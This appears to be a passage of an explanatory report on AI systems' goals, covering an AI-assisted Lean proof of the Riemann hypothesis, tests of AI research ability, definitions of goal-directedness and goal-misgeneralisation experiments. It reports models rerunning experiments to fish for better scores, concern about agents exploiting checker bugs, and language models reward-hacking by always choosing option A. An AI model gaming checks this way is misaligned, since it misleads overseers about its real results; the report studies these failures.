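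The Riemann hypothesis is now proved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's model Claude. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge began in an easier mathematical setting, then steered the search towards another where two ideas looked likely to combine. Alpöge also says Claude came up with something essential for the last part of the argument. So this result also came from combining parts, and a person chose where to look for them.

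Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, not as an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Nobody could check it by reading it, but *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that a computer can check that each step in Lean follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results.

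*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main mathematical library, confirmed that the proof is correct. They started from an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis that was already in the library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem matched that statement exactly. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then examined an exported copy of the proof that could not run hidden code. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems rest only on three standard axioms.

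When a proof is this long, it is natural to doubt the program that checks it. AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in the number of bugs found in Lean's core and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this without being asked, but wrote a checker with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That checker accepted Alpöge's proof.

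Mathematicians do not yet understand from this proof why the hypothesis is true. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The result also weakens an older doubt about AI in mathematics, that successes picked out afterwards from a long list of problems may only show which ones happened to be easy for AI. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's remark that AI was good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems" in one such list, when it had helped with about fifty and some six hundred remained. But people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*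 (Mowshowitz, 2026). Yudkowsky adds that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. One success does not show how often such attempts fail, and an attempt with Claude a few months earlier had not resolved the hypothesis.

### When checking is slow or noisy

Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that people can test conclusively, including AI research. He may be right, but AI's measured results at inventing new training methods are much weaker so far.

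*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each with 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, had to invent a way of further training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

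On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure was 15% when training times were similar. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2% of the human method's gain, according to the full report, Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Owen and Bye treat this as no improvement.

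A proof checker can reject a bad step in seconds, but testing a training method requires training a model. If each test took 30 hours of processor time, 3,000 hours would be enough to test only 100 candidates, and an idea that the model proposes once in 10,000 attempts would have a 1% chance of being among them. Test scores also vary by chance, and both models reran nearly identical experiments until one happened to score better, although they had acknowledged in their own records that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The test was an unreliable checker, like the one in the equation example, but here the models deliberately searched for the checker's mistakes.

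The human method was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but both still fell short of it, so lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. Astra did best, with a method based on a partial copy of the human one. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the original and gave up after several bad results. Because both models had probably seen the answer already, their scores don't show whether newer models invent better than Sol and Fable 5 did. Testing that would require comparing them against an invention that is not in their training data.

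Research with no fixed measure of success is even harder to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks overstate progress because they consist of narrow tasks with easily verified answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Radar Digital reports in *FrontierML* (2026) that in November 2026 five models also fell below the target on 25 machine-learning challenges that required them to design their own experiments and measures.

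### Whether this is extrapolation

The Riemann proof involved extrapolation by the convex-hull definition, but so does nearly everything else a large model does. The support definition, which concerns inputs, is harder to apply. The request to prove the Riemann hypothesis was familiar, since any large collection of text discusses the problem many times, and only the output was new. But a language model takes its earlier output as input, so its half-finished proof soon becomes an input unlike anything in the training data. Whether such an input lies outside the support depends on which texts "could" have occurred, and a mathematician could have written the same lines in 2020, although nobody did.

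By the loosest definition of extrapolation, which is any departure from the training distribution, the later stages of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost certainly qualify. In the review of quantum chemistry, every accurate answer counts as interpolation. That would include the proof, which seems a good reason to avoid that definition.

The model learned its weights from data, so its suggestions may get worse on unfamiliar problems, as the forecasts of strong cyclones did. Lean checks proofs using rules that were not learned from data and that apply equally to ten lines or 17 million. The model and Lean together can therefore be reliable where the model alone is not, provided that the model still sometimes makes the right suggestion. The networks that predicted Hurricane Lee would weaken had no such checker for their forecasts.

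The proof was foreseeable in principle. It follows from three axioms, so a program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually have reached it, though not in any useful amount of time.

### Who chose the problems

People set the goals that led to these new results. Alpöge had been interested in the Riemann hypothesis since student days. In July 2026, an MIT doctoral student and two University of California cryptographers separately gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra the same problem and obtained two proofs, as Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*.

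The programmer Dan Abramov left more of the choice of problem to the model. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026) recounts asking Claude to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system that includes infinitely large numbers. After a month of attempts, Abramov, who is not a mathematician, had a Lean proof of a conjecture that John Conway had posed 50 years earlier. For ordinary whole numbers, whenever ab = cd, the four numbers split into shared factors, as 4 × 15 = 6 × 10 splits into 2, 2, 3 and 5. Conway conjectured that this also holds for the system's infinite whole numbers. Claude suggested the problem, but Abramov decided to look for one and named the field.

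The earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, in August 2026, comes closest to an exception. Anthropic reports that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, as people had asked it to, but proved a different new theorem that nobody had asked for. The company calls this theorem an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

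## What it means to say that an AI system has a goal

People set the goals that led to the new proofs, but nobody told the delivery robot to go to the tram tracks. One engineer may say that the robot wants to be there, and another that it only steers towards ground without snow. Even if they agree about every turn the robot will make, they could disagree about whether it has a goal, because researchers use the word "goal" in at least three ways.

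### Behaviour that fits a goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the least demanding account. A system's behaviour in some setting is *consistent with a goal* if the system performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The system doesn't have to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. To test the robot, its operators would put it down at different places around the city and count how often it reached the tracks.

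Several goals can fit the same behaviour. If the tracks are the only cleared surface in the city, "reach the tracks" and "reach clear ground" fit every trip equally well, just as the two curves agreed between −π and π. The operators would need a new situation, such as a cleared car park, to tell the two goals apart.

Some behaviour is consistent with a goal but is weak evidence that the system has one. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Shah and colleagues avoid such cases by looking for a non-trivial task on which the system does nearly as well as possible, but they leave which tasks are trivial to judgement.

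It is harder to infer a system's goal from its behaviour when the system is incompetent. Suppose a chess program searches for checkmate in every position, but a bug makes it calculate bishop moves incorrectly, and it loses every game. Its behaviour is inconsistent with the goal of winning, although it searches only for ways to win.

### Goals that improve prediction

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. An engineer could trace the currents through its circuits or follow its program step by step. A human opponent can rarely do either, and instead assumes that the machine has the goal of winning, has information about the board, and will choose the most rational move. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. In his view, any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and desires, and there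 is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way. A lectern doesn't qualify, because assuming that it wants to stay put predicts nothing that people didn't already know.

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians with enough computing power could predict people from physics alone, so to them, people would have no beliefs. Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless finger movements, and the market responds to them all in the same way. Similarly, an engineer who computed the robot's every turn from its weights could miss that any other route to the tracks would have worked just as well.

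Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of description. A *device* maps each situation directly to an action, while an *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action towards it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent descriptions and the device descriptions, each averaged, give to the observed actions.

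In one test world, a triangle moves in four directions among four coloured balloons. Suppose it makes five moves, each in a different situation, and every one is the single best move towards the red balloon. A device might do anything in a situation it has not met before, so the device descriptions give these moves a probability of (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. The agent descriptions give the red balloon a 1 in 4 chance of being the goal, and an agent with that goal makes all five best moves with probability 1/6, averaged over all possible error rates. Multiplying the two gives the moves a probability of 1 in 24 under the agent descriptions. If agent and device were equally likely beforehand, the triangle is now about 98% likely to be an agent.

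*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Its score is how much more accurately we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random. A mouse choosing between two directions scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and 0.69, the maximum for two options, if it always does. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The lectern would score zero, because it can do only one thing.

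The score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing those responses. MacDermott and colleagues therefore expect to learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text. They also warn that the score describes behaviour in one distribution of situations, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they lead to different situations.

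The predictive account does not clearly settle whether a thermostat has a goal. We can describe the thermostat as a device ("if the room is colder than the setting, heat it") or as an agent ("keep the room near the setting"). Orseau and colleagues regard the two descriptions as about equally simple, so assuming a goal gains nothing. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, suggests also asking whether only a goal unites the system's different behaviours. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different signals, and only the goal unites them. A thermostat has just one way of warming a room, so the mechanical description already covers everything it does.

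Dennett accepts that the thermostat is a minimal case and that the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank. But engineers could give the thermostat a way to detect people shivering, the information that it is in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each addition, the machine would suit fewer other jobs, and it would be more reasonable to say that its states are about heat. On this view, rich behaviour strongly limits what a system can be like inside, even though the test concerns only prediction.

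### Outcomes represented inside the system

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system as planning towards *internally-represented goals* if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain favoured outcomes.

Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state of the world, another predicts how actions will change it, and the third predicts the reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and favours those with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model has learned to represent outcomes in the world, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals. It matters which model contains the goal, because if the reward model is wrong, improving the model that predicts the effects of actions may only make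 the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

Most networks have no separate part for rewards, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far such networks plan implicitly. Chess provides some evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied a network from the program Leela, using puzzles that are hard to solve without thinking ahead. A simple probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's internal activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors can override this look-ahead, so a plan found inside the network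 may not determine the move.

The representational account does badly when attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behaviour but nothing inside the system represents that goal. Dennett once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing in the program represented the goal of getting it out early.

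*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) describes how a chess program could move its queen early without representing that as a goal. The program might consider its weakest pieces first and reject any move that is not aggressive enough. Few opening moves are aggressive, so it would reach the queen too soon. Or good opponents might threaten its knights in a way that only the queen can answer, in which case the early queen moves are the opponents' goal. Cummins concludes that such a program does not think it should move its queen early, and would not think so even if its code contained that rule, because executing a rule differs from representing it. This position is consistent, but an opponent who accepted it would still have good reason to attack the queen when it came out early.

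### Four systems compared

| System | Does its behaviour fit a goal? | Does assuming a goal improve prediction? | Does it represent outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, a steady temperature | Hardly | No, it predicts nothing |
| Chess program | Yes, if it plays well | Yes | Yes, if it searches ahead |
| Maze agent | Cheese in some mazes, a corner in others | Yes, with two goals | It represents the cheese's position |
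| Language model playing a thief | Yes, within the scene | Yes, until the scene changes | Possibly |

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves through mazes containing cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so neither goal fitted all its behaviour. The researchers used three distances in the maze to predict, with 82.4% accuracy, whether the agent would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was 71.4% accurate.

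In one of the network's layers, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity of those channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 values often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. This is good evidence that something inside the agent represents the cheese and influences its choices. It doesn't establish what Ngo and colleagues require, because the network might steer towards the cheese without predicting where any move would lead.

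Suppose a user asks a language model to play a thief trying to steal a diamond. The thief's goal fits the model's text and helps to predict the next line. So does the goal of doing what the user asked, which also predicts that the model will stop playing the thief when the user asks for a recipe. Ngo and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the goals of the people whose writing they imitate. The model may therefore represent the thief's goal, and that goal may shape its text, without influencing its other conversations. The distinction between the two goals matters less if the model can act, because a model with access to a museum's alarm system could help to steal a real diamond while playing the part.

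### Coherent preferences

When a system has to choose between options, researchers can check whether its choices fit together. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, call preferences coherent if each option can have a single score s such that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and adding the same number to every score does not change the result.

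Suppose the robot's operators let it choose 100 times between each pair of three surfaces. It chooses tracks over pavement 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and pavement over road 67% of the time (2 to 1). Scores of 1.79 for tracks, 0.69 for pavement and 0 for road reproduce both figures. Because the odds multiply, these scores also imply that the robot should choose tracks over road by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

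| Choice | Coherent | Wrong strength | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks over pavement | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Pavement over road | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Tracks over road | 86% | 60% | 30% |

With 100 trials, chance would typically move the 86% by three or four points, so 60% would be a real violation. This could happen if the tracks ran along the road and the robot's camera often confused the two. The order of the three surfaces would still be clear, but no set of scores would match how strongly the robot prefers one surface to another. In the circular case, the surfaces have no order, because the robot prefers tracks to pavement, pavement to road, and road to tracks.

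Brown and Young tested maze agents by fitting scores to three quarters of the pairs of options, then using those scores to predict which option the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. This test can expose circular preferences, but it would miss the error in the strength of the robot's preference, because it doesn't check how much more often one option is chosen.

Coherence is also weaker evidence of a goal than it may seem. A robot that chose at random would be perfectly coherent, because its choices would fit three equal scores. A robot that always turned towards the brighter surface would also be coherent, and it would need only a light sensor and two motors.

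### Testing a language model agent

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how a model behaved and searched for representations inside it. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The map always showed the whole grid.

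The grids were 7 to 15 squares on a side and ranged from open floors to dense mazes. The model chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. It did so 100% of the time on open floors and 67% of the time in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a particular direction or corner.

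The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys in games with progress. In such runs, "reach the goal square" does not quite describe what the model does.

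Arghal and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations just before it began writing out its reasoning. The best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It found walls poorly, but its estimates of the model's own position and the goal's position were on average less than two squares off, even on the largest grids. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the map that the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures come from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% figure probably overstates how many, because with only four possible moves, some mistakes would be correct on a wrong map by chance.

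The researchers also decoded the model's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% by guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by guessing, but it did worse on sequences this long after the reasoning. The accuracy of the recovered map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers interpret these results as a sign that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid to the choice of the next move.

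Arghal and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is initial evidence of goal-directedness and that the internal states are consistent with it, and they argue that behavioural tests alone are not enough. But their evidence from inside the model mostly shows what a probe can read, and a model that has just read a map might well hold a rough copy of it whether or not it uses the copy to plan. Changing the activations is a better test, as it was for the maze agent, but here it altered the model's choices only when the researchers changed every layer at once, at the text of the grid or just before the answer. They leave the causal link as an open problem. The goal in this experiment also came from the prompt, so the results concern how a model pursues an assigned goal, not whether it can acquire one of its own.

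### The meaning used from here on

In this report, "goal" means a *behavioural goal* unless stated otherwise. A behavioural goal is an outcome that a system's actions reliably bring about across situations, whatever goes on inside the system. The report uses this definition because most experiments with trained agents record only what the agents do. A thermostat has a behavioural goal, but a language model that plays a thief for one conversation does not have the thief's goal.

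## Systems that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal

If a delivery robot froze at the first snowdrift, it would be useless, a failure researchers call *capability misgeneralisation*. If it instead drives skilfully around barriers to the tram tracks and stays there with its parcels, it can still drive but has gone to the wrong place. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that lost its skills in one test and, in another, kept them but pursued the wrong goal. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner, which always visited the spheres in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed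 that partner past every obstacle, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting, and did far worse than random movement would have. Whenever the partner was present in training, following it had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order.

### Two definitions

The first formal definition comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It covers only reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in a new environment and its behaviour there still looks goal-directed. For the second condition they use the comparison of agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues, and require

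p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

on average, where τ is the agent's path. They tried this on example paths through a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be came out as 99.99% likely to belong to an agent. When the starting point moved and the path went nowhere in particular, the figure was 6.7%.

Shah and colleagues extend the idea to any learning system and add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. For example, a game agent might run past a coin because the coin is on a ledge higher than it learned to jump. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, its goal may have misgeneralised. Shah and colleagues would call this a failure of capability, which seems better because the agent could not have reached the coin whatever its goal was. However, their condition is somewhat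 vague about how much tuning is "a little", and they call their definition of capability provisional.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen because training data usually fit more than one goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns a user's taste in flights. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that put the user's past choices on top. The user's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, but the assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2, which also put those choices on top.

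| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Score with real weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past choice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New option | 4 | 0 | No | −4 | 4 |
| New option | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |

Both sets of weights fit the past choice, because the user's dislike of stops decided it. When both new options are direct, the assistant books the expensive night flight. It is still good at finding the flight with the highest score, but that flight is the one the user would like less.

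### The early experiments

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end.

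Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, and a higher share helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coins over just the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find them anywhere.

"Reach the right-hand end" could also describe more than one goal. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall. So the agent's movements fitted the goal "go right", while its reward estimates fitted "get to the wall", and neither had much to do with the coin.

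In another game, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so "open chests" and "collect every key" led to much the same behaviour. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal, useful only for opening chests, but the agent kept pursuing it when it no longer helped. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn such substitute goals more easily when these come up more often than the real goal or depend on simpler features.

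This failure can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each, the model asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. The examples fitted the intended rule, which was to ask for whatever is missing, but they also fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also stated the intended rule in words. Even so, when given 6 + 2, where nothing was missing, Gopher asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after the user told it.

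An agent's own actions can also put it in a situation it did not meet in training. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent was rewarded for collecting apples and could pick up shields to protect itself against monsters. Each training game ended after 25 steps, when monsters almost always remained. In longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games did not keep favouring shields once the monsters were gone.

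Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure. The examples show that it can happen but are poor evidence of how often it does.

### Colour, shape and chance

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This suggests the agent had learned to go to yellow things rather than to lines.

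Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this maze and reached a less clear-cut conclusion. The agents receive an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies mainly on the green grid can still find a yellow gem but can barely detect a red line.

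Researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the training mazes. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, while their navigation stayed mostly intact. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's preference between green and red lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of what looked like a preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of colour channel. There were also rare outliers, such as one agent out of 512 that had learned to find white lines but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Even after carefully studying one agent's goal, a developer could get a different goal by retraining with a different seed.

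### Agents with different training histories

In 2026, Brown and Young varied how they trained agents to find one object in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The object could be black, red or blue, and a cross, diamond, plus or ring, which made 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then copied each agent and trained each copy on one of the eight red or black objects as a second goal, which added 96 agents. Another 190 trained with a worthless second object in some of their mazes, for a total of 298.

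Each test maze contained two objects, drawn from 24 kinds that included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. Each agent faced all 276 pairs 100 times. The agents' choices were mostly consistent across pairs, even though training had never rewarded a choice between two goals and they might have wandered about or gone to either object at random. Excluding near-ties, preference scores predicted the more frequent choice in held-out pairs with 89.73% accuracy.

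Among agents trained without distracting objects, shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. For example, an agent trained on red crosses went for crosses of any colour. There were exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds that went mainly for red objects.

This looks like the opposite of the yellow gem result. Brown and Young attribute the role of shape to their convolutional network, but the earlier agents used convolutional networks too. Whether such agents learn colours or shapes more likely depends on the particular colours and shapes, in which case there is no general answer. Brown and Young's red and blue each appear in only one colour grid, and a diagonal line may be harder to recognise than a cross.

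Early goals also persisted. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither earned it any reward in the second stage. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal had much higher scores than in similar agents that had never trained on them.

When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Training agents on red crosses after red diamonds strengthened their preference for red, but gave them a much weaker preference for crosses than training on red crosses alone. An agent that already goes to red things will reach a red cross, so further training has little to correct. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order.

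### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

where φ is a list with a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 for everything else. The matrix S is the same for all agents. It describes how readily training strengthens each feature and how far the agents confuse features with one another.

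The simulated agent reaches its goal, as opposed to running out of time, with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Training adjusts w to increase

p + τ · h(p), where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The function h is largest when p is one half, so this term stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. Without distracting objects, each step changes w by an amount proportional to

(1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

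The change shrinks to zero when v reaches 1/τ. The best fit to the data was τ = 0.698, so training continues until the goal's value is about 1.43, which corresponds to a success rate of 81%.

Training thus adds whatever value the goal still lacks and divides it between the goal's colour and shape according to their strengths. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds. The table shows the results of a simplified version of the method, in which all values start at zero and the agents never confuse one feature with another.

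| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

After the agent trains on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of 0.81 because it is red. Its value has to rise by only 0.63 more, and two thirds of that rise, or 0.41, goes to crosses. The value of diamonds does not change. This agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross about 55% of the time, although its latest training was entirely on crosses. If the order were reversed, it would choose the blue cross 63% of the time. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, training on one would not affect the values learned from the other, so the order would make no difference.

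The full method has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.71% of cases, again excluding near-ties, and in 79.03% when Brown and Young compared only the runs that ended at one of the objects. On the first measure, a version that considered only the last goal was correct in 77.28% of cases, and one that considered all the goals but not their order was correct in 87.10%. An agent's history therefore matters a great deal, but the order of its goals matters much less on average than one would expect from the individual examples.

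The researchers measured these percentages on the same agents they used to fit the method, but its error was almost as low on agents they had left out. When they fitted it only to agents with one goal, its error on agents with two goals was about half that of guessing.

The main weakness is that Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can reverse a preference, so the method may predict what a training history tends to produce without reliably predicting what a particular agent will do. The method also adds up separate values for colour and shape, so it could not represent an agent that pursues red crosses but not other red things or other crosses.

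### Is the goal new?

On one view, moving the coin revealed a goal the CoinRun agent already had. Its weights did not change when the coin moved, and it had run to the right-hand end throughout training. While the coin was there, observers had no reason to distinguish this from seeking the coin. Similarly, the sine and the polynomial were already different curves before anyone compared them at x = 4.

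Someone could object that this misses what people care about. The researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so, and nobody chose the right-hand end as a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness but produced humans who care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. It would be strange to deny that love was a new goal just because it had always gone along with having children. Learning that the robot's preference for tram tracks dates from the dry city also doesn't help its operators, whose parcels are still undelivered.

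Brown and Young's agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects that had never been goals, which seems to favour the objection. But latent policy gradients explain much of this as spillover from the training goals to similar objects. Nothing in the results has to be explained by a goal that appeared only during the tests.

As the objection states, the designers did not choose the goal, but this does not show that the goal arose in the new situation. The timing matters in practice because, if the goal was already there before release, testers could have found it and different training could have prevented it.

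The timing is less clear for systems that never stop learning. Shah and colleagues put such an agent in a world where it earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping as fast as possible and chopping sustainably required the same improvements. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, and it learned to spare some only after a long period with almost no reward. Here the agent's behavioural goal did change after the situation changed, because training was still going on.

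### Are these agents too simple?

A reasonable objection to drawing conclusions about language models from the coin and cheese experiments is that a language model has already learned about what people usually want from an enormous amount of text. It might therefore settle on the intended goal where a maze agent, which starts with random weights and learns about one small world, could not.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested this with a setup similar to CoinRun. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train language models on 1,266 of them. In training, the correct answer was always option A, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the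 answers shuffled.

The accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Some models still did the mathematics but no longer used it to choose an answer. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned its way to the right answer and then chose a wrong option on 66% of the test questions, according to another language model that acted as judge. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, put this at 19%.

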